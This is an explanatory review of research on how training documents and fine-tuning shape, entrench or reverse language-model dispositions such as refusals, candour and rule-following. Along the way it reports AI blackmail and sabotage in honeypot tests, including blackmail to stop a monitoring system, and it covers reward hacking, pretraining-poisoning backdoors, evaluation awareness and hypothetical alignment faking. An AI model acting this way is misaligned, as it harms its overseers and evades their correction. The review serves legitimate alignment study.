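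Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effect of their training faded, while that of Tice and colleagues' lasted, because theirs started with a model that was already an assistant. That can't be the full explanation, because their experiment on mentioning AI started with a base model, and conventional fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion. Reinforcement learning did not, which agrees with what Hu and colleagues found for reward hacking. The amount of text may also explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues used at least 100 times as much.

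### Stated traits and actual conduct

Google DeepMind compared the two formats in Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. Its researchers used a written list of good traits to produce two sets of text: documents, such as blog posts and emails, that describe Gemini as having the traits, and conversations in which the assistant shows them while giving advice. They tested the models in situations unlike those in either set. In one, the model plays a therapist while another model, acting as a client, tries to get it to endorse a delusion. In another, an auditor tries over five turns to make the model violate a particular trait, changing tactics as it goes.

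Training on conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, by amounts from mild to significant. Training on documents was less reliable, helping on most tests but not all, though it often added to the effect of the conversations. Documents were better at teaching the model to describe its character. When the researchers asked for, say, five principles that should guide a language model, training on documents made the answers match the list of traits much more closely than training on conversations alone did.

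This study doesn't settle which format is better in principle, because the researchers found the documents hard to get right. They worked for weeks without a positive result, and their early attempts often severely damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of an assistant seemed to help, as did deciding in advance which trait each document would show, through what action and why. They also removed a recurring plot in which someone criticises Gemini and later realises that Gemini was right. They did not test most of these changes separately.

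Conversations caused their own problems, which bear on the distinction between disposition and style. An early set was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but taught it to ask every time, even for "What is 1+1?" The models also copied formatting habits. When the researchers removed examples that opened by validating the user's feelings, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its tendency to confirm delusions stayed about the same, so the change was in style rather than conduct. The researchers see an advantage in documents because they can describe good answers without passing on such habits.

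*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, also reports broader changes from conversations than from documents. Models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their views less on questions further from the training topics, but their behaviour changed on a separate task that measures gender bias. Other models, trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy or excessive medical diagnosis, changed their attitudes on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on other tasks stayed the same.

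The two halves of that study differ in content as well as format. The conversations expressed a political identity, which connects opinions on many subjects, while the documents presented facts about one industry or practice. A model can learn that factory farms cause suffering without learning anything about its own character. The positive results from Anthropic and from Tice and colleagues all involved documents about how AIs behave. Whether a document describes the assistant may therefore matter as much as whether it looks like ordinary text.

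### Is pretraining only a minor influence?

Some researchers doubt that text about AI has much effect on finished assistants. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a scenario about dangerous AI that Tice and colleagues used as material for some of their test questions. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to critics who say that publishing such scenarios could help bring them about. It argues that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. As evidence, it says that Claude doesn't act like the Terminator and seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write online care less about these things. The group also expects reinforcement learning to take up a growing share of computing power, and so probably to have a growing influence on values, though it concedes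 that no formal argument connects the two.

The group reads Hu and colleagues' study as support for the argument, since the documents there were far more prominent than scattered web pages would be, and simple post-training removed most of the effect. OpenAI's later results also support it. Tice and colleagues' results count against it, because 1% of the data made a difference that lasted through millions of conversations. But their synthetic documents were still much more focused than natural text, and the effect in the harmful direction, which worries the critics, was weak.

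One reader replied that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation is unlike anything in its post-training. Kutasov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for blackmail by Claude 4 models. Nearly all of those models' safety training consisted of chats without tools, so the role of agent in the honeypots was unfamiliar to them. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character, and without that character it drew more on what it had read about AIs in general. On this account, pretraining has little influence in ordinary chats and much more in rare situations, where serious harm may be more likely.

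Another reader asked whether a model might protect the goals it acquired in pretraining by pretending to be aligned. The AI Futures Project answered that this would require the model to be able to pursue goals by the end of pretraining. The project expects models to gain this ability during reinforcement learning, which would mostly replace any earlier goals.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that values introduced only after pretraining can remain shallow. It adds value-aligned assistant identities to the pretraining data, and its abstract reports better alignment and robustness with no loss of ability. If that holds for larger models, the share of computing power spent on a training phase poorly predicts how much that phase influences the model.

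Text written by AIs could also create a loop, in which one model's bad habits enter the web and reach its successors. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests this by giving a model a trait, having it write documents, training a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeating the cycle. Further rounds mostly did not strengthen the trait. This gives no sign of a runaway effect, though the experiment was many orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining.

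### Can models see through synthetic documents?

Another worry is that documents about good AIs will work on today's models but backfire on more capable ones. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text and why. A future model might detect that thousands of stories about kind AIs share a machine-written style and that nothing else in its training data refers to them. It could infer that its developers had tried to manipulate it. It might then imitate a familiar character from fiction, the hero who discovers that his world is an illusion and turns against those who built it.

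Training texts may not need to pass as real to be effective. In work on false facts, Slocum and colleagues' models came to treat plausible claims as true even when the documents containing them were labelled as synthetic. Kutasov and colleagues' stories were plainly fictional, yet training on them reduced blackmail. A story can make a kind of character more familiar without persuading anyone that it happened. Developers could therefore label the texts honestly, which would leave no deception for a model to discover.

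But those experiments used models that may have had little ability to reason about their own training. Slocum and colleagues planted beliefs with tens of millions of tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion. The planted claims that contradicted basic knowledge also stayed brittle. As models learn more about how developers train them, a claim such as "AIs like you always behave well" could start to conflict with what they have learned.

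Another reply is that a base model probably can't reflect on its situation while it is learning from the documents, and by the time it can, the documents have already given later training a better starting point. To resent them, the model would have to recall them in detail and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text that developers use. This makes resentment less likely but still possible, and no experiment has yet shown a model becoming distrustful for this reason.

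OpenAI's researchers raise the more immediate possibility that documents about alignment make models better at recognising tests. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI that chooses to behave well while being observed. A model could learn from them to behave well in general, or only when a scenario looks like an evaluation, and its score would improve either way. OpenAI's experiment didn't control for this, and the researchers recommend that future studies measure it.

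## How easily further fine-tuning reverses what was taught

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant again, for example to adapt it to their own documents. This can undo earlier training, and researchers use it to test how deep that training went. They train a new behaviour into a model, fine-tune the model on something else, and count the examples or training steps until the model returns to the behaviour it had before.

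Suppose a model usually guesses when it doesn't know an answer. A developer teaches it to admit ignorance instead, then fine-tunes it on confident replies, and after 40 of these it guesses as often as it did at first. That count depends on the replies, the size of each weight update and the test questions, so it is only comparable with counts from the same set-up. We also can't tell from the count why so few replies were enough. The old habit may have survived beneath the new one, or guessing may be easy to teach to any model.

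If the model starts guessing again after further fine-tuning on recipes, that is better evidence that the old habit was still there than if it does so after fine-tuning on confident replies, which teach guessing directly.

### Refusals that disappear and return

Most of this research concerns refusals of harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on a few examples could weaken refusals, and that harmless, widely used datasets also weakened them, though less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that fine-tuning could still consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps.

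Lost refusals can return just as quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, a chat model went from refusing every harmful request in a test to refusing none after brief fine-tuning. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Safety training typically uses over 100,000 examples, so these ten probably reactivated what the model had already learned.

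How much safety a model loses also depends on the style of the requests. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, which asked for lists in some versions and poems in others. Safety dropped most on harmful requests that asked for the same style as the training data. Mixing in instructions without the style words reduced the effect, and adding safety examples in the matching style preserved refusals best.

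The kernel view of fine-tuning would predict this if requests in the same style depend on some of the same weights. The effect also makes formats harder to compare, since a lesson could seem durable only because the later training data looked unlike the test.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. Later work such as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses the idea to explain why safety training is fragile.

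In this argument, training is a form of compression. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, a program can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so lowering the loss makes the stored text shorter. When a model of limited size compresses several datasets together, it saves the most space by fitting the largest one well.

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of later data. Ji and colleagues measure how well the model compresses the first two with normalised rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Their theorem relates the changes in these rates as $D_3$ grows:

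$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional, with the constant factor omitted. The result applies when $k$ is very large and $l$ is very small.

Suppose a developer uses 1 trillion tokens for pretraining, 1 billion for alignment and 10 million for later fine-tuning. Then $k$ is 1,000 and $l$ is 0.01. If the hidden constant is 1, fine-tuning that changes the rate for pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token changes the rate for alignment text by 0.1 bits per token. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same pull. With 100 times as much alignment data, $k$ would be 10.

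The formula depends on the amount of data, not its format, so a billion tokens of documents about candid AIs would give the same $k$ as a billion tokens of candid conversations. The effects of training on documents might still last longer because documents resemble pretraining text, but the theorem can't represent this, since it assumes the datasets are independent of one another.

The theorem also assumes that the model is trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last. It further assumes that the probabilities of text segments in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few values are much larger than the rest. Ji and colleagues consider this second assumption their main theoretical limitation.

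The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the change. It defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher rate should mean better compression, but it interprets a rise as a loss. The theorem therefore supports the claim of a larger effect on the alignment data from later data better than it supports the claim of forgetting, and the case for forgetting rests on the experiments.

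Ji and colleagues first tested resistance, meaning that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original behaviour than back towards it. They saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones (forwards) and later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss between the first two snapshots was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The outputs of earlier snapshots may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the model had no tendency to return to its original behaviour.

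They then tested for rebound, where more thoroughly trained models revert faster. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

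The film-review test was close to the pretraining format because the models continued ordinary reviews from their first few words. Fine-tuning on negative reviews still quickly reversed the positive tone they had learned, so familiar text alone doesn't make training durable. But the negative reviews directly taught the opposite tone, so the quick reversal doesn't prove that the models were reverting to their pretrained behavior.

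### Recovery or easy relearning

To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure, as a control, how much fine-tuning it takes to teach the same behaviour to a model that never had it. In the candour example, the developer would fine-tune such a model on the same confident replies. These hypothetical results show how the comparison would work.

| Examples until the candid model guesses again | Examples until a model that never guessed starts to guess | Likely explanation |
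|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,000 | The old habit survived the candour training |
| 40 | 45 | Guessing is easy to teach, whether or not the old habit survived |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | The old habit no longer gives the model a head start |
| 2,000 | 45 | The candour training made the model resist the new lesson |

For facts, a simpler control is to test the model on people who do not appear in the retraining data, as *Spurious Forgetting* did in its recovery test. The retraining could not have taught the model these people's details, so the model must have kept them. Before the retraining, accuracy had fallen from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

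The refusal experiment had no such safeguard. Ten refusals could teach a rule that also covers new requests, and a model with no safety training might learn it just as quickly.

Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tries to distinguish the cases by examining the model's internal representations. Wang calls forgetting "true" if the representations of the old task have changed beyond a threshold, and "spurious" if they have not but the first output token no longer fits the task. Wang says spurious forgetting usually takes only 50 to 100 examples to repair, and attributes it to training that reaches only the first few tokens of a reply. However, some of the main measurements come from datasets for classifying requests and news posts, where the answer is usually a short label, so it is unclear how well they apply to a disposition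 that shapes a long reply.

A single measurement can also mislead because of when it is taken. In the collapse and partial recovery that Palit and colleagues studied, for most old facts the correct answer still ranked first among the old facts' answers, even at the lowest point. The recovery began once the network had learned the new facts, but without the usual rescaling of the network's activations, the collapse was permanent.

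Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of rebound that needs no separate force pulling the model towards its pretraining data. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives a wanted reply. In the simplest case, where each reply is a single token and learning about one reply doesn't directly affect another, a training step changes $S$ by

$$\Delta S \propto S(1-S)\Big[(1-S)\sum_j b_j^2 - S\sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_i a_i p_i - \sum_j b_j p_j\Big]$$

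Here $a_i$ is the share of wanted replies that take form $i$, $b_j$ is the same for unwanted replies, and $p$ is the probability of each reply in the new training data. The first two terms are the rebound, which depends on the model's current replies. The last two are what the model learns from the new data.

Suppose the model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its unwanted replies are spread evenly over ten forms. If it always uses the same refusal, the rebound is $0.1 \times 0.1 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.89$. If it uses ten refusals equally often, the rebound is $0.1 \times 0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.08$. The rebound is therefore about 11 times as strong with a single refusal. In a real model, pretraining still matters because it shapes the weights, which affect how training on one reply changes the others.

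Experiments on two base models fit this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained the models to refuse using four datasets, which ranged from a single fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. Models trained on less varied data lost their refusals faster, even when they started out equally safe and the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. A developer teaching candour would therefore do better with varied replies than with one stock sentence.

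Models fine-tuned on harmful advice also returned to roughly their original rate of misalignment after a few training steps on benign answers, so fast reversal is not specific to safety training.

Huang and colleagues tested whether anything remained after reversal by teaching a model a behaviour, training it away until the model's score matched its original level, and teaching it again. The longer the first round of training, the faster the model relearned. They also measured how probable the first round's answers were under each reversed model. For Gemma 2 2B in one run, the average log-probability per token on safe answers was −1.376 in the base model (a typical token probability of about 25%). In reversed models, it was −1.152 (about 32%) after a short first round and −1.041 (about 35%) after one eight times as long.

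The comparison with the base model partly supplies the missing control and suggests that some effect of the first lesson remained. But two-thirds of the increase was already present after the short first round, and some of it could come from general practice with such questions and answers. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure the forces it describes in models of this size.

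### What pretraining leaves in and what it leaves out

Ordinary text is full of confident guesses, so a model that never learned to guess would be hard to find. But researchers can train a model from scratch on data with a particular subject removed. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons, training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The stronger of their two filters removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

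The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's activations when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The unrelated text didn't teach the subject, so the model with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge. For knowledge, fast reversal therefore does show that something survived.

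O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. Suitable data may be a greater obstacle than computing power. They also tried to strengthen the filtered models with documents containing false biology, but found no compelling evidence that this helped. They suspect that the documents, which a language model had rewritten one at a time, did not form a coherent set of beliefs.

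Filtering knowledge out of the models did not remove their willingness to use it, since they could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on text filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge depends on precise facts found in a small share of the documents, while a propensity such as complying with harmful requests does not. A model that has seen few examples of a bad disposition may therefore still learn it easily, so fast reversal is weaker evidence about dispositions than about knowledge.

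Behaviour planted in pretraining can also last. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four behaviours in separate models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 0.1% of the pretraining data each time. Three were still measurable after both fine-tuning on conversations and preference training. One of the three, a bias towards certain products and false factual claims, appeared without any special cue.

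The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. The later safety training opposed this behaviour most directly, so the other three may have survived because nothing in post-training contradicted them. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that their models were not capable enough to learn the fourth behaviour properly.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their planted texts as conversations, so they left open whether prose would last longer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared the two in a 4-billion-parameter model after clean post-training. When the planted texts had stated the rule in ordinary prose, the model still produced the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% when conversations had demonstrated the rule.

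This is strong evidence that the form of a lesson can affect how long it lasts, but it concerns one fixed response to a specific cue. That cue rarely appears in ordinary conversations, whereas a disposition such as candour affects replies on many subjects, so chat training has more chances to change it. The broader trait that Tice and colleagues taught through documents survived chat training, although that training was not aimed at removing it. To compare the formats directly, researchers could teach candour to the same level in each, then count how many confident replies each model must be trained on before it starts guessing again.

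## Whether motives taught through documents steer later training

Examples of good behaviour rarely show why the assistant behaved well. An assistant that refunds an unhappy customer may care about fairness or about keeping the customer, and a model trained on the exchange could learn either motive. The two motives would lead to different behaviour in a later case where a refund is fair but would only lose money. If documents have already taught the model one motive deeply, training on the refund should reinforce that motive rather than the other. Testing this requires training examples that fit both motives, followed by situations in which the motives conflict.

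### A dispatcher with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues built such a test around their invented AI dispatchers, who assign crews to trading runs. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run only if its skill at least equals the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew with the longest wait, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry rank. The charter never mentions cost, so the researchers could change the prices to make its choice match or differ from the most profitable one.

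In one training example, a harbour clerk on the night shift needs three sailors for five days to crew a run of difficulty 4.

| Crew | Skill | Total quote in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest charges 40 coins to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for a specialty, for a total of $40 + 20 \times 15 + 65 = 405$. Kest is the only crew with enough skill, and also the cheapest. The assistant replies only with a line assigning the run to Kest, so either motive could explain the choice.

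Suppose Kest charged 400 coins to mobilise. Its quote would be 765, 1.5 times Uvara's. The charter would still require Kest, but a dispatcher who wanted to maximise profit would choose Uvara. The tests used conflicts like this one, and on average the charter's choice cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues made three versions of each model. They trained one on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, one on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control on unrelated text. All three then learned to converse from the same 100 million tokens of ordinary conversations and to do the dispatch task from the same 8,192 ambiguous examples. In further runs, the researchers replaced 164 of those examples (2%) with cases where the two motives conflicted and the assistant followed one of them.

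### What two per cent of the examples did

The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, after midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents. Each cell gives the share of choices that followed the charter, then the share that went to the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
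|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Unrelated text | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When all the later training examples were ambiguous, the documents steered learning as a deep motive should. Before training on the dispatch examples, the charter model chose the charter's crew 33% of the time and the cheapest crew 14% of the time. The control chose them 16% and 7% of the time, and most of its answers were unreadable. Both models therefore favoured the charter's crew by a little over two to one. After training on the same examples, the charter model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and the control did so 37% of the time.

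The 164 examples favouring profit removed most of this difference. The charter model still followed the charter slightly more often than the control did, but not in Gemma 3 27B (5% against 10% for the control). Baines and colleagues write that conflicting examples reversed the preference in both directions. Their full results for GLM-4.5-Air show a reversal only in the charter model, since the profit model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the crew the charter favoured.

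The paper variously gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The 164 examples had between 300 and 1,200 tokens each, so they total at least 49,200, which rules out the lowest figure. The 80,000 figure implies about 490 tokens per example and fits one pass through the data. Training made two passes, which may explain the highest figure. The loss covered only the assistant's replies, about 2% of each example, so each pass trained the model on roughly 1,600 tokens of conflicting replies. Most of those tokens were fixed wording around a crew's name.

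Dataset size alone is a poor predictor of how well the motive survived here. After the 2% of profit examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 15% of the time with 20 million tokens of documents, 13% with 190 million and 17% with 1 billion. The smallest run used a slightly different recipe, but Gemma 3 27B showed no clear trend either. Counting every pass, the charter model trained on about 1,200 times as many tokens of charter documents as of conflicting examples. If size decided the outcome, the examples should hardly have mattered, and adding documents should have protected the motive. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity also implies that what a model learns from a larger body of earlier data should change less.

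This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how well a model compresses its earlier training text. A model could assign every run to the cheapest crew and still predict charter documents well.

The result makes more sense if we count evidence instead of tokens. A charter-following dispatcher and a profit-maximising one would give the same answer to an ambiguous example, so the 8,028 ambiguous examples don't change the odds between the two motives. The other 164 examples, 2% of the data, held all the evidence about which motive to follow. Suppose the documents set the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the charter, and a profit-maximising dispatcher is 20 times as likely to choose a cheap, unqualified crew. One conflicting example would cut the odds to 9 to 20, a 31% chance of the charter motive, and another would cut them to 9 to 400, or about 2%. Neural networks learn less efficiently than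 this, but 164 examples is still a lot.

The same reasoning explains why a few demonstrations could replace so many documents. In Gemma 3 12B, training on 50 million tokens of charter documents raised charter choices from 22% to 65%. Training on 164 examples favouring the charter, without the documents, also raised them to 65%, and combining the two raised them to 88%. The examples had an advantage because they came from the same task as the test. Even so, a developer who can demonstrate the behaviour gains far more per token by demonstrating it than by describing the motive.

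The 2% result is weak evidence that the charter motive was shallow in the first place, because the conflicting examples taught the opposite behaviour directly. It is stronger evidence that developers can't rely on documents about good motives to counter the mistakes that real post-training data contain, since the documents gave little protection against a small, consistent set of them.

### Endorsing a motive without acting on it

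After training with the 2% of profit examples, the charter model still talked like a charter follower. Baines and colleagues compared it with the version given only ambiguous examples. They quizzed both on the charter's rules, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a fairness policy assigns the next order to a supplier whose orders the company has cancelled twice, but another supplier is cheaper. The two models scored about the same on the quiz, recited the charter about equally often, and were similarly likely to put rules before profit in their answers, so an evaluator who only talked to them would not have found the difference.

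One explanation is that the two kinds of test resemble different parts of the training data. Questions about the charter resemble the documents, which discuss it at length, while a list of crews and prices resembles the fine-tuning examples. The 164 examples may have changed what the model does with such lists and little else. In that case the charter motive could still guide the model in other tasks, but Baines and colleagues didn't test other tasks that required action.

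Telling charter-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B to follow the charter, while giving only its name, did not make them follow it more often. Only pasting the full rules into the prompt clearly helped. The models could recite the charter in conversation but didn't reliably apply it when told to.

The conflicting examples also made GLM-4.5-Air more sensitive to price. After training on ambiguous examples, it kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew's price rose relative to the cheapest crew's, but after training with the 2% of profit examples, it chose the charter's crew far less often as the price rose. The model seems to have learned to weigh the charter against cost, which testing at a single price would not have shown.

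Baines and colleagues found a similar gap under reinforcement learning with Gemma 4 26B. They trained its base model on the documents, added the weight changes to the finished assistant (a method called grafting), and then taught it the ambiguous task in different ways. According to the paper's text, charter documents raised charter choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but its full table shows a rise of 20 points, from 20% to 40%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and every version chose the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases.

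Both motives earn the same reward on an ambiguous task, so the reward alone can't explain why the models moved towards choosing by price. When the model could reason in writing, the documents helped moderately at first, and their effect shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. OpenAI had also found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, but here the model clearly still had the knowledge.

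### Rules that the examples leave out

Developers also hope that documents will cover situations that their fine-tuning examples don't. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that all followed the charter, but only five of its seven rules ever affected the answers. The documents also included the other two, the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals.

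Models trained with the charter documents and controls trained without them both learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents added nothing there. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. GLM-4.5-Air, the larger model, did generalise, but it still broke these two rules nearly half the time with the documents.

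Even this gain depended partly on worked cases in the documents. When the researchers replaced worked cases of the two rules with an equal amount of description, the gain shrank in both models. It reportedly fell "by a factor of" 0.73 in one and 0.35 in the other, which could mean the share lost or the share kept. A separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B gives clearer numbers. After ambiguous fine-tuning, documents with worked cases raised charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents with only descriptions raised them to 37%.

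Descriptions were about as effective as worked cases at teaching the profit motive. With either kind of document, Gemma 3 12B chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time, compared with 69% for the control. "Choose the lowest total" is a single idea that the model had already learned, whereas the charter is a sequence of unfamiliar rules. Worked cases may therefore matter most for complicated principles, like many of those in a real constitution.

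The researchers repeated the test with Python 4, an invented programming language. Their documents described eight main rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The other four included writing logical operators in capitals and grouping the digits of large numbers. The table shows how often models used these other four rules when a problem called for them.

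| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Models that had not read the documents almost never used these rules, so the documents clearly taught the rules. But fine-tuning on half of the language weakened the models' use of the other half, even though the researchers kept only solutions that ran without warnings and so shouldn't have contradicted the missing rules. The larger models lost little when fine-tuned on few examples, which suggests that a developer could limit the damage by fine-tuning less.

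With reinforcement learning, by contrast, what the model learned spread slightly to rules that hadn't been demonstrated instead of fading. A grafted version of Gemma 4 31B rarely used any of the rules at first. After a short round of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on problems that required only the demonstrated rules, it used those rules over 70% of the time and the others about 20% of the time.

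These failures did not show up in the success rate. Models solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules, but almost always with a workaround, such as multiplying two matrices with ordinary lists instead of the language's own operator. A developer who checked only whether the programs worked would have concluded that the models had learned the rules.

### Documents that excuse reward hacking

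The documents in the dispatch experiments supplied a motive for an invented job, whereas Jose and Stastny tried to change the meaning of something the model already knew. They had found that inoculation prompting kept their models from becoming broadly misaligned when learning to cheat, and they tested whether documents could do the same in advance. If this worked, a developer could protect a model against later training that the developer doesn't control.

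They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. One, an essay from an imagined 2035 issue of *Scientific American*, describes how the technology industry came to value AIs that exploit loopholes. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones. They then used reinforcement learning on the programming problems from their inoculation experiment to reward the model for cheating, such as ending the program before the tests could run.

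Before the reinforcement learning, the document-trained model passed every kind of belief test, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues' work on false facts. It described reward hacking favourably, treated the documents' claims as true in related tasks, and held its position more often than the original model under self-criticism and in debate. It also rated examples of cheating from the later training more highly, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's.

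The documents still gave no protection against misalignment. Jose and Stastny scored misalignment by averaging ten measures, including an automated auditor's ratings and a scenario in which the model can frame a colleague for misconduct. The document-trained models that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, while models that learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five. The document-trained group also had a higher average on each of the ten measures.

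Part of this gap existed before any cheating. On one measure, which gives the model a chance to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, training on the documents alone raised the score from about 0 to about 0.9. Leaving that measure out gives a fairer estimate of what the later training did.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
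| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Document-trained | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to cheat therefore increased misalignment about four times as much in the document-trained model. When the researchers trained that model on corrected problems that it couldn't cheat on, its misalignment score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the cheating. The document-trained models started cheating sooner, but extra practice is unlikely to explain the difference because both groups cheated almost all the time by the end.

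Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. This is plausible, because a text that defends reward hacking has to mention the usual objections. The *Scientific American* essay opens with an AI that drives in circles to collect points and calls the episode a warning. Mayne and colleagues (2026, cited by O'Brien and colleagues) found that models struggle to learn negated statements from documents. A document that raises an objection to reject it could therefore still teach the objection.

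The documents may also have excused a different behaviour from the one the model learned. The essay praises AIs that find loopholes and tell their developers about them, and one of the belief tests describes an AI that reports a flaw in detail. During reinforcement learning, the model earned reward for exploiting the loophole, whether or not it reported anything. A model that had absorbed the documents could reasonably still treat silent cheating as bad. The trained model's favourable ratings of such cheating count against this explanation, but Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

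### New associations and old ones

Jose and Stastny ran a positive control to check whether documents could steer this kind of reinforcement learning at all. They wrote about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) claiming that AIs that exploit loopholes also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. One document is a museum label describing the supposed discovery of this pattern. Reinforcement learning on the same problems then taught the model to cheat.

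The resulting model gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to moral questions significantly more often than the original. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat without them produced this increase. The model must have combined the two lessons, that AIs that cheat are consequentialists and that it had become an AI that cheats.

Jose and Stastny propose that documents can form a new association but can't easily override an old one. The original model had no noticeable link between cheating and consequentialism, but it presumably linked cheating with bad character, which is why learning to cheat made it misaligned. In the mixture model, documents would easily add weight to a persona that has no strong rival, but a few hundred million tokens might be too few to outweigh an association built up over trillions.

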